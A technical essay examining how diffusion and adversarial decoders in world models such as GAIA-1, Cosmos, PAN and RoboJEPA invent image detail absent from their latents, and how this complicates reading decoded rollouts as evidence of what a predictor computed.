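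The Flair scans showed whether there was a tumour, but CycleGAN went beyond filling gaps and overrode that information to match the training population. However, a world-model decoder normally trains on latents paired with their true frames, which is closer to the conditional adversarial setup and its milder bias. The comparison between CycleGAN and L1 also mixes two differences, since CycleGAN used unpaired data as well as an adversarial loss. Small differences between settings mean little because the classifier was 80% accurate and each setting had one network, but these limitations are much less likely to explain the reversal at the two extremes.

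Other researchers have since used the effect on purpose. *Mammo-GAN-Assisted Deep Network Training Scheme for Lesion Detection* describes a CycleGAN trained on one set of images of normal breast tissue and another of suspicious lesions. One half of the trained system adds lesions and the other removes them. Outside medicine, *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) tries to suppress objects that unpaired translation between day and night scenes adds to the background. Its method flags a background pixel if a classifier scores any object class above "background" there, then trains the translator to keep flagged pixels distinct from objects.

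Diffusion models and networks that reconstruct scans from fewer measurements can make similar errors. *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that diffusion models hallucinated when a scan contained a kind of tumour missing from their training data. Generating the unfamiliar region separately reduced misdiagnoses by 40% on medical images and 25% on natural ones. According to the review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, the organisers of the second fastMRI challenge found hallucinations in many of the top-performing models, some of which made abnormal structures look normal. The hallucinations did not show up in SSIM, a standard score of image similarity.

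Paired training seems to help preserve lesion detail. In *GAN-Based Cross-Modality Brain MRI Synthesis*, a CycleGAN trained on paired scans kept lesion boundaries reasonably well, whereas unpaired training could blur tiny lesions. Diffusion models came closest to the true scans in fine lesion detail.

### How a diffusion decoder commits

Chen, Girdhar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers*, describe a particularly simple diffusion decoder, DiTo, which they train together with its encoder. A training step takes an image x and its latent z, draws random noise ε and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes image and noise:

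x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The decoder D receives the noisy image, the time and the latent, and learns to predict the direction from image to noise by minimising

‖D(x_t, t, z) − (ε − x)‖²

To decode a latent, the diffusion decoder starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction back to t = 0 in 50 steps. This description leaves out a constant of 0.00001 in the noise schedule.

A diffusion decoder is trained with a squared error, the same kind of loss that makes a regression decoder blur. It avoids the blur because each prediction averages only over images that fit both the latent and the partly denoised picture, and fewer images fit as the picture becomes clearer.

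Suppose again that the cup's colour is a single number, 1 for red and 0 for blue, and that the network is ideal. At t = 1 the noise contains no information, so the network's estimate is 0.7, a muddy mix of red and blue. If the starting noise is −0.84, the estimate falls to about 0.53 by t = 0.5 and below 0.01 by t = 0.2, so the cup comes out blue. Any starting value below about −0.52 leads to blue, and any value above it leads to red. Gaussian noise falls below that threshold 30% of the time, which matches the share of blue cups. The decoder uses its own unfinished picture as evidence about the scene, so a chance feature of the noise ends up as a definite colour.

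Different stages of diffusion decoding determine different parts of the image. Chen and colleagues note that high noise levels concern global, low-frequency information. In *Sample What You Can't Compress*, Birodkar, Barcik and colleagues (2024) found that an image's overall structure was already present after only two decoding steps. If a latent did not record whether there was a saucer under the cup, the early steps would probably determine whether one appeared, and the late steps would fill in the grain of the table.

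Chen and colleagues enlarge the latent's grid to the size of the image and stack it onto the noisy image as extra channels. In *SSDD*, Vallaeys, Verbeek and Cord (2025) also use the latent to adjust the normalisation layers inside the network. Birodkar and colleagues first turn the latent into a rough picture with a plain decoder, then give this picture to the diffusion decoder along with the noisy image. In all three designs the latent is available at every step, but the decoder learns to use it only where that lowers the training error. When little noise remains, the noisy image already shows most of what the latent could add, so the latent should matter most in the early steps.

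### A prior that runs without the latent

Birodkar and colleagues used condition dropout, blanking out the information from the latent in 10% of training examples. In those cases the decoder had to denoise an image with no other information about the scene, so it learned what images are like in general. With the latent blanked out, the trained decoder would generate pictures from this prior alone.

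The usual reason for condition dropout is *classifier-free guidance*, a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to trade variety for quality. At each step the decoder makes one prediction with the latent and one without. In the form given by *I^2G* (2025), the guided prediction is

(1 + w) · D(x_t, t, z) − w · D(x_t, t, ∅)

where ∅ stands for the blanked-out latent and w for the strength of guidance. At w = 0 the decoder uses the latent in the ordinary way. As *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains, stronger guidance moves the prediction further from the unconditional one, which gives the condition more effect.

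Guidance doesn't make a picture more faithful in details that the latent doesn't record, such as the colour of the cup. In the idealised case, guidance samples images in proportion to p(x|z)^(1+w) / p(x)^w. If 70% of all cups are red and the latent holds no information about colour, red has the same probability in both terms. The decoder therefore still invents a colour every time, and the cup is red in 70% of images, as it would be without guidance.

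Suppose that half of all cups are red and the latent holds a weak clue that raises the probability of red to 70%. The decoder draws a red cup 78% of the time at w = 0.5 and 97% of the time at w = 3. Someone who decoded this latent repeatedly at w = 3 would wrongly conclude that it almost determines the colour.

Real guided samplers follow this formula only approximately, but experiments show the same loss of variety. In a two-dimensional toy problem in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025), guidance removed outliers but concentrated the samples in the centre of the distribution. Birodkar and colleagues got their best results at a guidance scale of 0.5, so even modest settings used in practice could make resampling look more reassuring than it should.

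### Steps and decoder size

A diffusion decoder that uses only one denoising step can behave much like a regression decoder. If an ideal network goes from pure noise to the final image in one step, it outputs its first estimate, which is an average of the images consistent with the latent. Consistent with this, Vallaeys and colleagues found that one step gave real decoders the best peak signal-to-noise ratio, while measures of perceptual quality improved up to an intermediate number of steps and then got worse.

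They trace the later decline to adding LPIPS, a loss that compares images by neural-network features, to the diffusion loss. LPIPS shifts the direction the decoder learns, so the path from noise to image is no longer straight, and many small steps follow it poorly. It also means the decoder isn't trained purely to sample from the posterior. They settled on eight steps, large at the beginning and small at the end.

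Their final decoder, however, needs only one step and still gives varied results. They obtained it by *distillation*, in which a copy of the decoder learns to reproduce in one step what the original produces in several. The noise still selects among possible images, so the number of steps alone does not show whether a decoder averages or samples. *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026) also uses distillation, to make decoding fast enough for real-time use.

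Model size also affects the decoded images. Reconstructions are commonly scored with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the neural-network features of two sets of images. When the two sets are the original and decoded images, the score is called *rFID*, and lower is better. Chen and colleagues' rFID improved from 8.91 for their smallest model to 7.95 for their largest, and they report that the reconstructions also became more faithful to the input. They trained the encoder and decoder together, so part of that improvement may come from a better latent. With a frozen latent, a larger decoder can get closer to the best reconstruction the latent allows, but it can also learn a richer prior.

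### More realism from the same number of latent values

Developers of image generators, which also run on latents, have measured how much realism a diffusion decoder adds without a larger latent. Birodkar and colleagues compared one with an adversarial decoder at several levels of compression. The mildest level reduced each patch of 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 colour values, to 8 numbers, and eight times that compression reduced it to one. The diffusion decoder scored better on CMMD at every level, and its lead grew with compression. CMMD compares populations of images, so it counts here as a measure of realism, although Birodkar and colleagues call it a measure of distortion. The diffusion decoder scored worse on peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares each image with its original.

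In example images at eightfold compression, the adversarial reconstructions lost a lot of fine detail that the diffusion decoder "is able to sample effectively". With only one number per patch, the diffusion decoder must be filling in much of that detail plausibly rather than recovering it from the original image.

Vallaeys and colleagues later reduced rFID at the same latent size, from 0.87 with a standard adversarially trained autoencoder to 0.46 with their smallest model, which also decoded 1.4 times as fast. Their 48-million-parameter decoder, about as large as the standard one, reached 0.39. *DGAE* (2025) reports that a diffusion-assisted decoder can work with a smaller latent without losing precision. The most extreme of these is *Planning in 8 Tokens* (2026), whose world model compresses an image into eight tokens and relies on a generative decoder for fine detail.

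Part of the diffusion decoder's measured gain over the adversarial one depends on matching the training loss to the score. Chen and colleagues' largest diffusion model had an rFID of 7.95 when trained on the diffusion loss alone, compared with 4.14 for an adversarial model of the same size. Adding LPIPS, which the adversarial model already used, lowered the diffusion model's rFID to 3.53. Yet they thought that even the version without LPIPS produced better-looking images than the adversarial model.

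rFID cannot detect whether a detail is in the wrong picture. If someone shuffled the reconstructions so that each was paired with a different original, the score would not change. *DecQ* (2026) lists an rFID of 0.61 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.9 decibels for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. A representation autoencoder, which decodes the features of a frozen vision model, has a similar rFID of 0.69 but a ratio of only 19.1 decibels, which corresponds to about six times the squared error. Systems with nearly equal realism scores can therefore differ greatly in accuracy, though this gap doesn't measure the effect of the decoder because the two systems have different encoders.

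### What the inventions look like

Adversarial decoders tend to add fine texture and crisp edges. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (2025) credits adversarial losses with high-frequency detail and plausible structures. Chen and colleagues found that the standard adversarial decoder often produced artefacts in text, symbols and finely detailed regions, while their diffusion decoder drew small text and symbols better. This is an advantage when the latent contains the text or symbols, but when it doesn't, the diffusion decoder may invent them without the artefacts that could have warned a viewer.

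Birodkar and colleagues decoded the same latents ten times with a diffusion decoder to see where its invented detail varied. Only finely textured regions changed, while large areas of similar colour stayed the same. On the example table, the wood grain would differ from sample to sample, but a plain cup would keep its colour. However, they trained their encoder to preserve images, so its latents probably recorded colours and objects well. If latents omitted these, colours and whole objects could vary too.

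How much a detail varies also depends on the developers' aims. *Flow to the Mode* (2025) trains and samples its diffusion decoder to favour a few high-quality reconstructions over the full range of possible ones. If red cups are more common than blue ones, such a decoder might draw red nearly every time, even from a latent with no information about colour.

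## What builders report their decoders adding

Developers of large world models are fairly open about how much they leave to the decoder. Their technical reports describe both the latents the predictor computes and the video people see, so a reader can work out what the decoder has to generate.

*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving model that Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of video from London. Cosmos is NVIDIA's family of world models for robots and vehicles. *PAN* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a general-purpose simulator that takes instructions in ordinary language. All three have built-in decoders, whereas RoboJEPA, the robot model by Zholus and colleagues, has a post-hoc one. In the table, a token is one entry from a fixed list, like a word in a dictionary.

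| System | What the decoder receives | What it outputs | What it has to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 | 576 tokens per frame, for 6.25 frames a second | 25 frames a second | Fine texture, and three of every four frames |
| Cosmos (token-predicting models) | One token for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels over 8 frames | Every frame | Fine texture, and much of the motion within each 8 frames |
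| PAN | 256 vectors per chunk of video, the instruction and the previous chunk | The next chunk | Whatever these inputs leave open |
| RoboJEPA | 300 vectors per frame, for 5 frames a second | 20 frames a second | Appearance that the vectors omit, and three of every four frames |

### Frames without tokens

GAIA-1's encoder compresses each frame of 288 by 512 pixels by about 470 to one, into 576 tokens with 8,192 possible values each. The predictor handles only 6.25 frames a second to keep its sequences short, which raises the ratio of final video to tokens to about 1,900 to one. This ratio overstates how much the decoder invents, because most of a missing frame can be worked out from the similar frames around it.

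Hu and colleagues also wanted the compressed tokens to carry meaning rather than fine texture, so they trained the encoder to match the features of DINO, an image model that captures what kind of thing each part of a picture shows. The 6.5-billion-parameter predictor then handles the layout of the scene and how it changes, and a 2.6-billion-parameter diffusion decoder adds realistic detail.

The decoder first draws the frames that have tokens, at 6.25 a second, then doubles the frame rate twice. To fill each gap, it receives the images on either side but no tokens. A rollout of 26 predicted frames, about four seconds long, becomes 101 frames, 75 of which have no tokens. If a pedestrian's foot is on the kerb in one predicted frame and on the road in the next, the decoder uses what it has learned about walking to draw the step. This is usually harmless, but a brake light that flashed on and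 off within the 0.16 seconds between two predicted frames would be missing from the tokens, and the decoder could show it only by chance.

Training discourages the decoder from depending completely on tokens, even for frames that have them. Hu and colleagues hid each token with a probability of 15%, or about 86 tokens per frame, which they say "helps the model generalize beyond relying on tokens for information" and makes the video steadier. This is sensible for a simulator that people watch, but it also trains the decoder to cover gaps smoothly, which is a problem for someone who wants to know what the predictor computed.

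### Steadiness that comes from the decoding procedure

Hu and colleagues found that they had to trade off how well the video reflected the tokens against how consistent it was over time. Their decoder can denoise each frame separately or denoise several frames together as a video, and they blend the two predictions:

ε̃ = w · ε_image + (1 − w) · ε_video

Here ε_image is the prediction for separate frames, ε_video is the prediction for the whole sequence, and w is the weight. They set w to 0.5, apply the blend at a random quarter of the denoising steps, and use the video prediction alone for the rest.

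The conflict is easy to see when the predictor is inconsistent. Suppose its tokens describe a parked van in one frame, a slightly different van in the next, and then the first van again. A decoder that treats the frames separately would show the van flickering, which reflects the tokens accurately. A decoder that treats them as a video would tend to draw one steady van, because vans in real videos do not flicker. The steady version looks better but hides a fault in the prediction.

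GAIA-1's decoder decodes a long rollout a few frames at a time, using frames it has already decoded as context. Hu and colleagues also found that starting at the end of the rollout and working backwards made objects more stable and reduced flicker at the horizon. They adopted this as their standard method.

They do not explain why decoding backwards helped, but the motion of the car suggests a reason. As the car drives forward, distant objects grow larger and show more detail. A decoder working forwards has to keep adding detail to objects it first drew as a few pixels, while one working backwards starts with the close view and shrinks it. Whatever the cause, the stability of objects in the video depended on the decoding procedure as well as the predicted tokens.

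When a decoder works backwards through a rollout, it draws a distant van partly from the close-up of the same van it has already drawn for a moment seconds later. The earlier frame can therefore show details that were not in the tokens for that moment, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the world model had predicted them from the start.

This affects how much weight to give the abilities that Hu and colleagues report from watching the videos. In one example, they forced the simulated car to steer into the path of an oncoming vehicle, which then manoeuvred to avoid a collision. A manoeuvre like that lasts many predicted frames and moves a large object across the picture, so it probably comes from the tokens. They also report that the camera pitches and rolls realistically over speed bumps. Those movements are quicker and subtler, and the decoder trained on the same kind of footage, so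 it could have contributed more to them than to the manoeuvre.

As in CADRE-based models, the predictor never receives the decoded frames, so when the decoder steadies a van or adds detail to it, the change does not affect the rest of the rollout.

### A second model to remove blur

Some Cosmos models predict video one token at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Their encoder compresses video about 3,000 to one, replacing each patch of 16 by 16 pixels over eight frames with one token from a list of 64,000. The lightweight decoder that NVIDIA trained with this encoder sometimes produced blur and visible artefacts, so NVIDIA's engineers adapted a video generator with 7 billion parameters to serve as a diffusion decoder. This decoder is larger than the smallest predictor, which has 4 billion parameters.

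This decoder produces video in two steps. The diffusion model first turns the tokens into a finer code, which has 16 numbers for each patch of 8 by 8 pixels over eight frames. An ordinary decoder then turns the finer code into video. During training, the engineers encoded each video both ways, and the diffusion model learned to produce the finer code from the tokens.

Comparing how well each code reproduces real videos gives an estimate of how much detail the diffusion model has to supply. On NVIDIA's own test set, the peak signal-to-noise ratio is 29.3 decibels for the coarser code and 35.1 for the finer one, so the coarser code leaves nearly four times the squared error. The diffusion model has to make up this difference using only the coarser tokens. Some of the detail it adds may be recovered from those tokens, since a lightweight decoder probably doesn't use everything they contain,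 but the rest has to come from the model's prior.

In NVIDIA's examples, the diffusion decoder sharpens the video and preserves content such as the road, the cars and the overpass, but it adds new texture to the concrete.

The two-step design could also mislead someone who tests only the final decoder. That decoder would pass, because it reproduces real videos accurately and adds little of its own, but the detail is invented one step earlier. A useful test has to start from the coarse tokens and include both steps. RoboJEPA is similar: its diffusion decoder also generates the kind of code that one of the Cosmos encoders produces, which a frozen Cosmos decoder turns into pixels.

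Some invented detail in Cosmos comes from outside the decoder. In some rollouts, objects rose into the picture from below for no reason. When NVIDIA's engineers inspected 100 test cases by eye, the 4-billion-parameter model failed in 15% of cases when it started from one frame and in 1% when it started from nine. The 12-billion-parameter model failed in 2% of cases when it started from one frame. The failure rate depended on the predictor's size and on how much past video it received, so the predictor, rather than the decoder, was probably the main cause.

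### Using the decoder to train the state

In GAIA-1 and Cosmos, the decoder turns a finished prediction into video. Liu and colleagues give it a larger role in PAN. They argue that a world model should learn by decoding its predictions and comparing the result with what happened, and they call this generative supervision.

Liu and colleagues mainly criticize the JEPA approach, which RoboJEPA follows, and see two dangers in it. The latents can collapse, for example by becoming identical for every scene, which makes them perfectly predictable but useless. They can also lose details that affect what happens next. If the model has to reconstruct the next observation, losing such a detail causes an error, so training pushes the model to keep it. According to a theorem they cite, a model that reconstructs the next observation well must also predict its latent well, but the reverse need not be true.

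Liu and colleagues answer LeCun's objection about unpredictable detail, such as the leaves on roadside trees, by arguing that the reconstruction does not have to be perfect. PAN generates video in chunks, and its decoder uses the previous, still partly noisy chunk as context. The noise hides fine pixel detail but preserves the scene's layout, objects and direction of movement. The predictor can then model mainly what persists, while the decoder generates the fine detail.

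On this view, invented detail is something to engineer rather than a defect. Zholus and colleagues similarly chose a generative decoder for RoboJEPA so that it would fill in the movement between latents. Leaving this to the decoder is reasonable if the video is for watching or training on, but it becomes a problem when someone treats the video as a readout of the latent.

The case for generative supervision is weaker for PAN, as Liu and colleagues trained it, than it is in principle. They built the encoder and predictor from an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, and kept it frozen throughout. Joint training changed only the decoder and 256 learned query vectors that extract the predicted state from the frozen model. Reconstruction errors could therefore change which information the state took from the model, but they could not train the encoder to keep details it discarded.

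PAN's decoder also receives the instruction text and the previous chunk of video along with the state. If a red cup is visible in the previous chunk, the decoder can copy the colour from there, so leaving the colour out of the state causes little error. If the instruction is to pick up the cup, the decoder can get the movement from the text. Generative supervision therefore mainly helps the state retain information about the next chunk that neither of these inputs supplies.

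An experiment by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. When they removed the predictor and kept the decoder, short simulations remained accurate, but longer ones became less consistent, and the actions of people and robots were simulated less well. The predicted state therefore contributes, but a short clip in which the robot picks up the cup as instructed is weak evidence about that state, because the decoder can produce such a clip without it.

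Two further choices make PAN's pictures harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues decode with a guidance scale of 4. In the usual convention, where 1 means no guidance, this equals w = 3 in the earlier cup example, which is strong enough to make a weak clue look almost decisive. They also re-encode each decoded chunk and add the result to the state, so an invented saucer can become part of the simulated world, like the weapons in DIAMOND's frames.

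PAN's pictures can also affect decisions. In one set of tests, a separate vision-language model proposed several actions, looked at PAN's simulation of each and chose the most promising. This raised success by 26.7% on open-ended planning tasks and 23.4% on structured ones, compared with the same model alone. Some other world models lowered success on certain tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that those models' simulations looked realistic enough to seem helpful but got the consequences of actions wrong. They acknowledge a similar weakness in PAN. Its decoder comes from Wan 2.1, a video generator built for realism rather than correct physics, and it can draw interactions that look plausible but could not have happened.

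### Motion between latents

RoboJEPA's predictor computes five latents for each second of video, and its decoder, which has about 800 million parameters, renders 20 frames a second. The decoder trains on 33-frame clips in which every fourth frame has a latent, nine in total. It has to generate the other 24 frames without one.

Zholus and colleagues argue that a fairly small decoder is enough because the predictor's low rate leaves little motion to fabricate between latents. This seems backwards, since a lower rate leaves longer gaps in which more can happen. At five latents a second, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels five centimetres between latents. The motion is small only if the robot and everything it touches move slowly, which is often true of robot recordings but depends on the data rather than the decoder.

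They also write that the decoded video covers exactly the same motion as the latents. The video covers the same period, but the latents fix only where things are at each end of a gap. A gripper could knock a cup and lose contact with it within a 0.2-second gap. The latents might show the cup upright before and after, and the decoder would have to fill in whether it wobbled in between. A cup that rocked exactly five times a second would be in the same position in every latent, just like a cup at rest.

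A latent computed from a single frame can also record an object's position but not its speed or direction. A ball on a table can look the same in a still photograph whether it is resting or rolling, apart from any motion blur. A video decoder given only such a latent would have to supply the velocity from its prior. This is an inference from what a single frame contains, and none of the four systems works in quite this way. RoboJEPA's decoder receives several latents in a row, so it can estimate an object's average velocity from the change in position.

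The same gap can affect the predictor. When a RoboJEPA rollout starts from a single moment, the planned actions specify how the arm will move, but not how a ball that is already rolling will move. The predictor has to predict the ball's motion without that information. If it predicts that the ball is at rest, the decoder will accurately render that wrong prediction as a stationary ball.

### How far to trust RoboJEPA's decoder

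Zholus and colleagues argue that their decoder mostly shows what is in the latents, since the latents are dense, the decoder uses no guidance, and it needs only two denoising steps.

For a frame of 240 by 320 pixels, the encoder produces a grid of 15 by 20 vectors with 1,664 numbers each. That is 499,200 numbers, more than twice the frame's 230,400 colour values. RoboJEPA's latents are therefore large enough to hold details such as the colour of a cup and the shape of its handle. They may not hold them, though, because the encoder did not learn to reproduce pixels and its numbers may be highly redundant. How closely the decoder reproduces unseen real frames would be better evidence of what the latents contain. Even dense latents contain little information about what happened in the frames between them.

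Decoding without guidance removes one known source of false certainty. Zholus and colleagues could have used guidance, because they blanked out the latent in 10% of training examples, but they considered decoding without it the most faithful option for visualisation.

Zholus and colleagues think two denoising steps are enough because the latents settle most of a frame's appearance. They may be right, but the two steps are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because a two-step decoder can also draw nearly the same picture every time when the latents allow more than one. Suppose again that a cup is red with probability 0.7 and blue otherwise, and that 100 numbers in the code the decoder generates are all 1 for red and all 0 for blue. In the first step, an ideal decoder estimates 0.7 for every number. Suppose the second step starts from an equal mix of this estimate and random noise with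 a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is already closer to red than to blue, and over 100 numbers that small difference usually outweighs the noise, so the decoder draws a red cup about 98% of the time rather than 70%.

With many steps, the same decoder would draw red 70% of the time. Real decoders are not ideal, so the exact figure doesn't apply to RoboJEPA. But the example shows that a decoder can produce sharp, consistent pictures after two steps even when the latent leaves the colour open. A resampling test would have to use many steps to reveal that the colour is open.

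All three reasons also concern latents of real frames. Zholus and colleagues trained the decoder only on these, and the predictor's latents differ from them. The predictor outputs a single latent and is trained to minimise absolute error. When several futures are possible, the expected error is lowest at the median of each number taken separately, which can combine parts of different futures into a latent that fits no real scene. The prediction error shrinks as the models grow, but the curves that Zholus and colleagues fitted to it level off well above zero. The decoder therefore always has to decode latents somewhat unlike those it was trained on.

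### Do contact and folding emerge with scale?

Zholus and colleagues use the decoder to compare predictors of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Each predictor starts from the same moment of a recording and receives the same recorded actions, and its decoded rollout appears above the real video. Smaller models blur contact between gripper and object, as well as structured changes of shape such as folding. The team concludes that these interactions appear only when the predictor is large enough.

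The comparison is good evidence that the predictions improve. Every rollout uses the same encoder and decoder, so a consistent difference between the pictures has to come from the predictors. The decoder also never receives the real future, so if a large predictor's rollout shows a cloth folding at the right time and in the right direction, and a small predictor's does not, the large predictor's latents very probably contain more information about the fold.

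The change from blurry to crisp images is weaker evidence that an ability suddenly appears. A small predictor's latents are further from the real ones the decoder was trained on, and the decoder may turn unfamiliar latents into blur. Once the latents are close enough to those of a real fold, the decoder could fill in a crisp, typical fold. A gradual improvement in the latents would then look like an abrupt change in the images. The images also don't show how much of the fold the predictor computed. The latent might specify every crease, or only that the cloth is now half its former size.

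The prediction error falls smoothly as models grow. A curve that Zholus and colleagues fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. A smooth average could still hide a sudden improvement in the few parts of the image where the cloth folds. Measuring the error of the latents in those parts alone would help show whether this happens, and would not require a decoder.

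The planning results do not depend on the decoder, because RoboJEPA chooses actions by comparing latents. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to push a bag of flour 10 to 15 centimetres towards a target. The arm was in the same position at the start and in the goal image, so the planner could make progress only if the predictor represented how pushing affects the bag. No model succeeded until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, and in practice only models with at least 2 billion parameters did. The standard for success was lenient, since the bag only had to move towards the target. Even so, the results support the claim that larger predictors capture contact better.

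Tests with a real arm complicate the claim:

| Task | Success, 22 million parameters | Success, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 30% | 67% |
| Lift it and keep hold of it | 2% | 50% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 17% | 27% |

The improvement in lifting fits the idea that larger models better represent what a closed gripper does to an object. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping. But the smallest model grasped objects in 30% of attempts. Perhaps a planner can grasp a cup without predicting contact, by moving the gripper to its position in the goal image and closing it. Or perhaps the small model's latents contain more information about contact than the decoder shows. Both explanations are consistent with the success rates.

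None of the planning tasks involved folding, so the evidence for the claim about folding is mainly decoded pictures. The claim about contact has support that does not depend on the decoder.

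## Generative or plain decoders for looking inside a latent

RoboJEPA's developers chose a diffusion decoder to inspect its latents, but other researchers with the same aim have chosen a plain regression decoder because they considered it better for interpretation. One research group at Meta has used both. It decoded its video model V-JEPA with diffusion in 2024, then used a regression decoder for the successor, V-JEPA 2, which six of the eight V-JEPA authors also worked on.

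### Many pictures from one latent

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, argued for diffusion decoders. They studied image encoders trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. Many of these encoders learn to give similar latents to altered copies of the same photograph, such as cropped or recoloured ones. Researchers had mostly judged the encoders by how well a classifier worked on their latents, which reveals little about any other information the latents hold.

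Their decoder, RCDM (representation-conditioned diffusion model), learns to remove noise from ImageNet photographs given the latent of the clean photograph, usually 2,048 numbers. One layer reduces these to 512, which adjust the normalisation layers throughout the denoising network. Bordes and colleagues used no labels or guidance and trained a separate decoder for each encoder.

RCDM uses a decoder that samples because a deterministic one, like Dosovitskiy and Brox's, produces only one image per latent. Several samples can be compared using the rule behind the resampling test, that whatever they all share is in the latent and whatever varies greatly is not. RCDM's sharp samples were also easier to read than the output of an older method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each image. The samples clearly showed that an encoder trained on labels had ignored the background, which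 was hard to tell from the older method's images.

Their main finding was that samples from the backbone latent of a self-supervised encoder barely varied and even kept an animal's pose and size, whereas samples from the projector latent varied widely. The backbone is a large network that produces the latent people use, and the projector is a small network on top of it that developers normally discard after training. Consistent with this, linear classifiers reached 69% to 75% accuracy on backbone latents and 61% to 65% on projector latents.

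Bordes and colleagues also altered a photograph, encoded each version and decoded the results. Shifting the picture vertically made no visible difference, but when they changed the object's scale, removed the colour or changed the background's palette, samples from the backbone latents changed accordingly. The encoders' backbones had therefore kept information that training seemed designed to remove, perhaps because the training objective acts on the projector.

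In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly to fool a classifier. RCDM then drew a lion from the latent of an encoder trained on labels, and the classifier also labelled the photograph a lion. RCDM had apparently shown what the latent encoded, even though the photograph showed a dog. With self-supervised encoders, RCDM still drew dogs until the alterations became visible to people.

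### Decoding predictions

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applied the RCDM decoder to I-JEPA, which predicts the latents of hidden regions of a photograph from a visible part. The decoder received the average of the predicted latents for one region and generated several images from it. The samples shared large object parts in the correct pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, but differed in fine detail and background. The researchers concluded that the prediction contained the object parts and their pose but not the fine detail or background, and that the predictor had correctly captured uncertainty about position.

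I-JEPA's predictor has no random input, so it produces only one latent for each region. If an object's position varies between images decoded from that latent, the latent doesn't specify the position, and the variation comes from the decoder's noise. It is still better for the predictor to leave the position unspecified than to encode a wrong one.

Averaging may also remove information before it reaches the decoder. When the researchers decoded whole photographs, they gave the decoder the mean of the latents for 256 patches, which can obscure what was in each patch. Some of the variation between samples could therefore come from the averaging rather than I-JEPA. In later tests on V-JEPA, a classifier using averaged latents recognised 56.7% of actions in the Kinetics-400 dataset, compared with 73.7% for one that learned how to combine them. Part of the difference may come from the second classifier's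 greater capacity.

Comparing samples from two encoders is safer than interpreting samples from one. The I-JEPA paper also decoded latents from MSN, which learns to give similar latents to altered copies of an image. The MSN samples varied more than the I-JEPA samples in the pose, scale and number of objects. Both decoders followed the RCDM design, so much of the difference probably came from the encoders.

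Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, ran a similar test on V-JEPA, which predicts the latents of hidden regions in a video. Their diffusion decoder received only the predicted latents and not the visible regions, a useful control that PAN lacks. The decoded samples fitted the visible surroundings in space and time. The decoder could get the information needed for that only from the predictions, so the samples support the claim that the predictions are grounded in the visible video.

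Bardes and colleagues also report that objects in some samples stay the same after being partly hidden, which they interpret as an understanding of object permanence. The evidence for this is weaker. If only some samples from a latent show it, their own rule doesn't establish that the latent contains it. A decoder that generates several frames together could also have learned to preserve partly hidden objects from real videos, where they stay the same.

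### One picture per frame

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used a plain regression decoder instead. They trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of video, then trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to forecast how the latents change as a robot arm moves. To view the forecasts, they trained the decoder on latents of real frames and applied it unchanged to the predicted latents.

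The decoder has no random input and draws each frame separately. Assran and colleagues chose both features to make it more useful for interpretation. For example, because each frame is separate, the decoder can't smooth over a jump in the predictions, as GAIA-1's video decoder could.

As in *Mind the Gap*, they compare pictures decoded from the latents of real frames with pictures decoded from a rollout of the same actions. In the rollout, the arm moves and the shelf stays in place, but by the last frame the cup is slightly too low, which suggests a predictor error.

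In a second comparison, the arm makes identical movements with the gripper closed or open. The cup moves with the closed gripper but stays where it is with the open one. Since the decoder has no noise and receives only latents, the difference has to come from the predictions. Assran and colleagues also see signs of a reasonable understanding of intuitive physics, including gravity and the constancy of objects and shapes. One pair of rollouts is too little evidence for that, because the predictor may only have learned that cups tend to move with closed grippers.

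### When all the samples agree

An experiment by Bordes and colleagues shows how their rule could mislead. They trained an encoder with VICReg, a self-supervised method, and trained a new decoder on its latents at each of three stages. After one pass through the training data, the latents mostly recorded colour and texture. The decoder for that stage turned the latent of a parrot into images of vehicles in similar colours.

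Anyone who can see the original image of the parrot will realise that the decoder invented the vehicles, but a person inspecting a rollout may have no original to compare against. If every sample showed a vehicle, the rule would lead them to conclude that the latent contained one, when it contained only colours that vehicles often have. A regression decoder would probably have drawn a coloured blur instead.

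A few samples can also agree by chance. Bordes and colleagues show three samples per latent when comparing altered photographs and seven when comparing encoders. Suppose again that a latent contains nothing about a cup's colour and the decoder draws red 70% of the time. Three samples will all have the same colour 37% of the time, and seven will agree 8% of the time. If the decoder draws red 95% of the time, seven samples will agree in about 70% of cases. More samples make chance agreement less likely, but they don't help if the decoder's prior always produces the same colour.

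A better test also compares samples from different latents. Let a be the colour of the decoded cup, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. Its total variance over many latents and samples has two parts:

Var(a) = Var_z(E[a | z]) + E_z[Var(a | z)]

The first part measures how much the average colour differs between latents. The second measures how much the colour varies between samples from one latent, which is all that the resampling test measures. The first part divided by the total is the share of the variation that the latent determines. In the earlier example of a weak clue, half of the latents give red with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. The two parts are 0.04 and 0.21, so the latent determines 16% of the variation. If the decoder draws every cup red, both parts are zero and the test cannot show whether the latent contains the colour.

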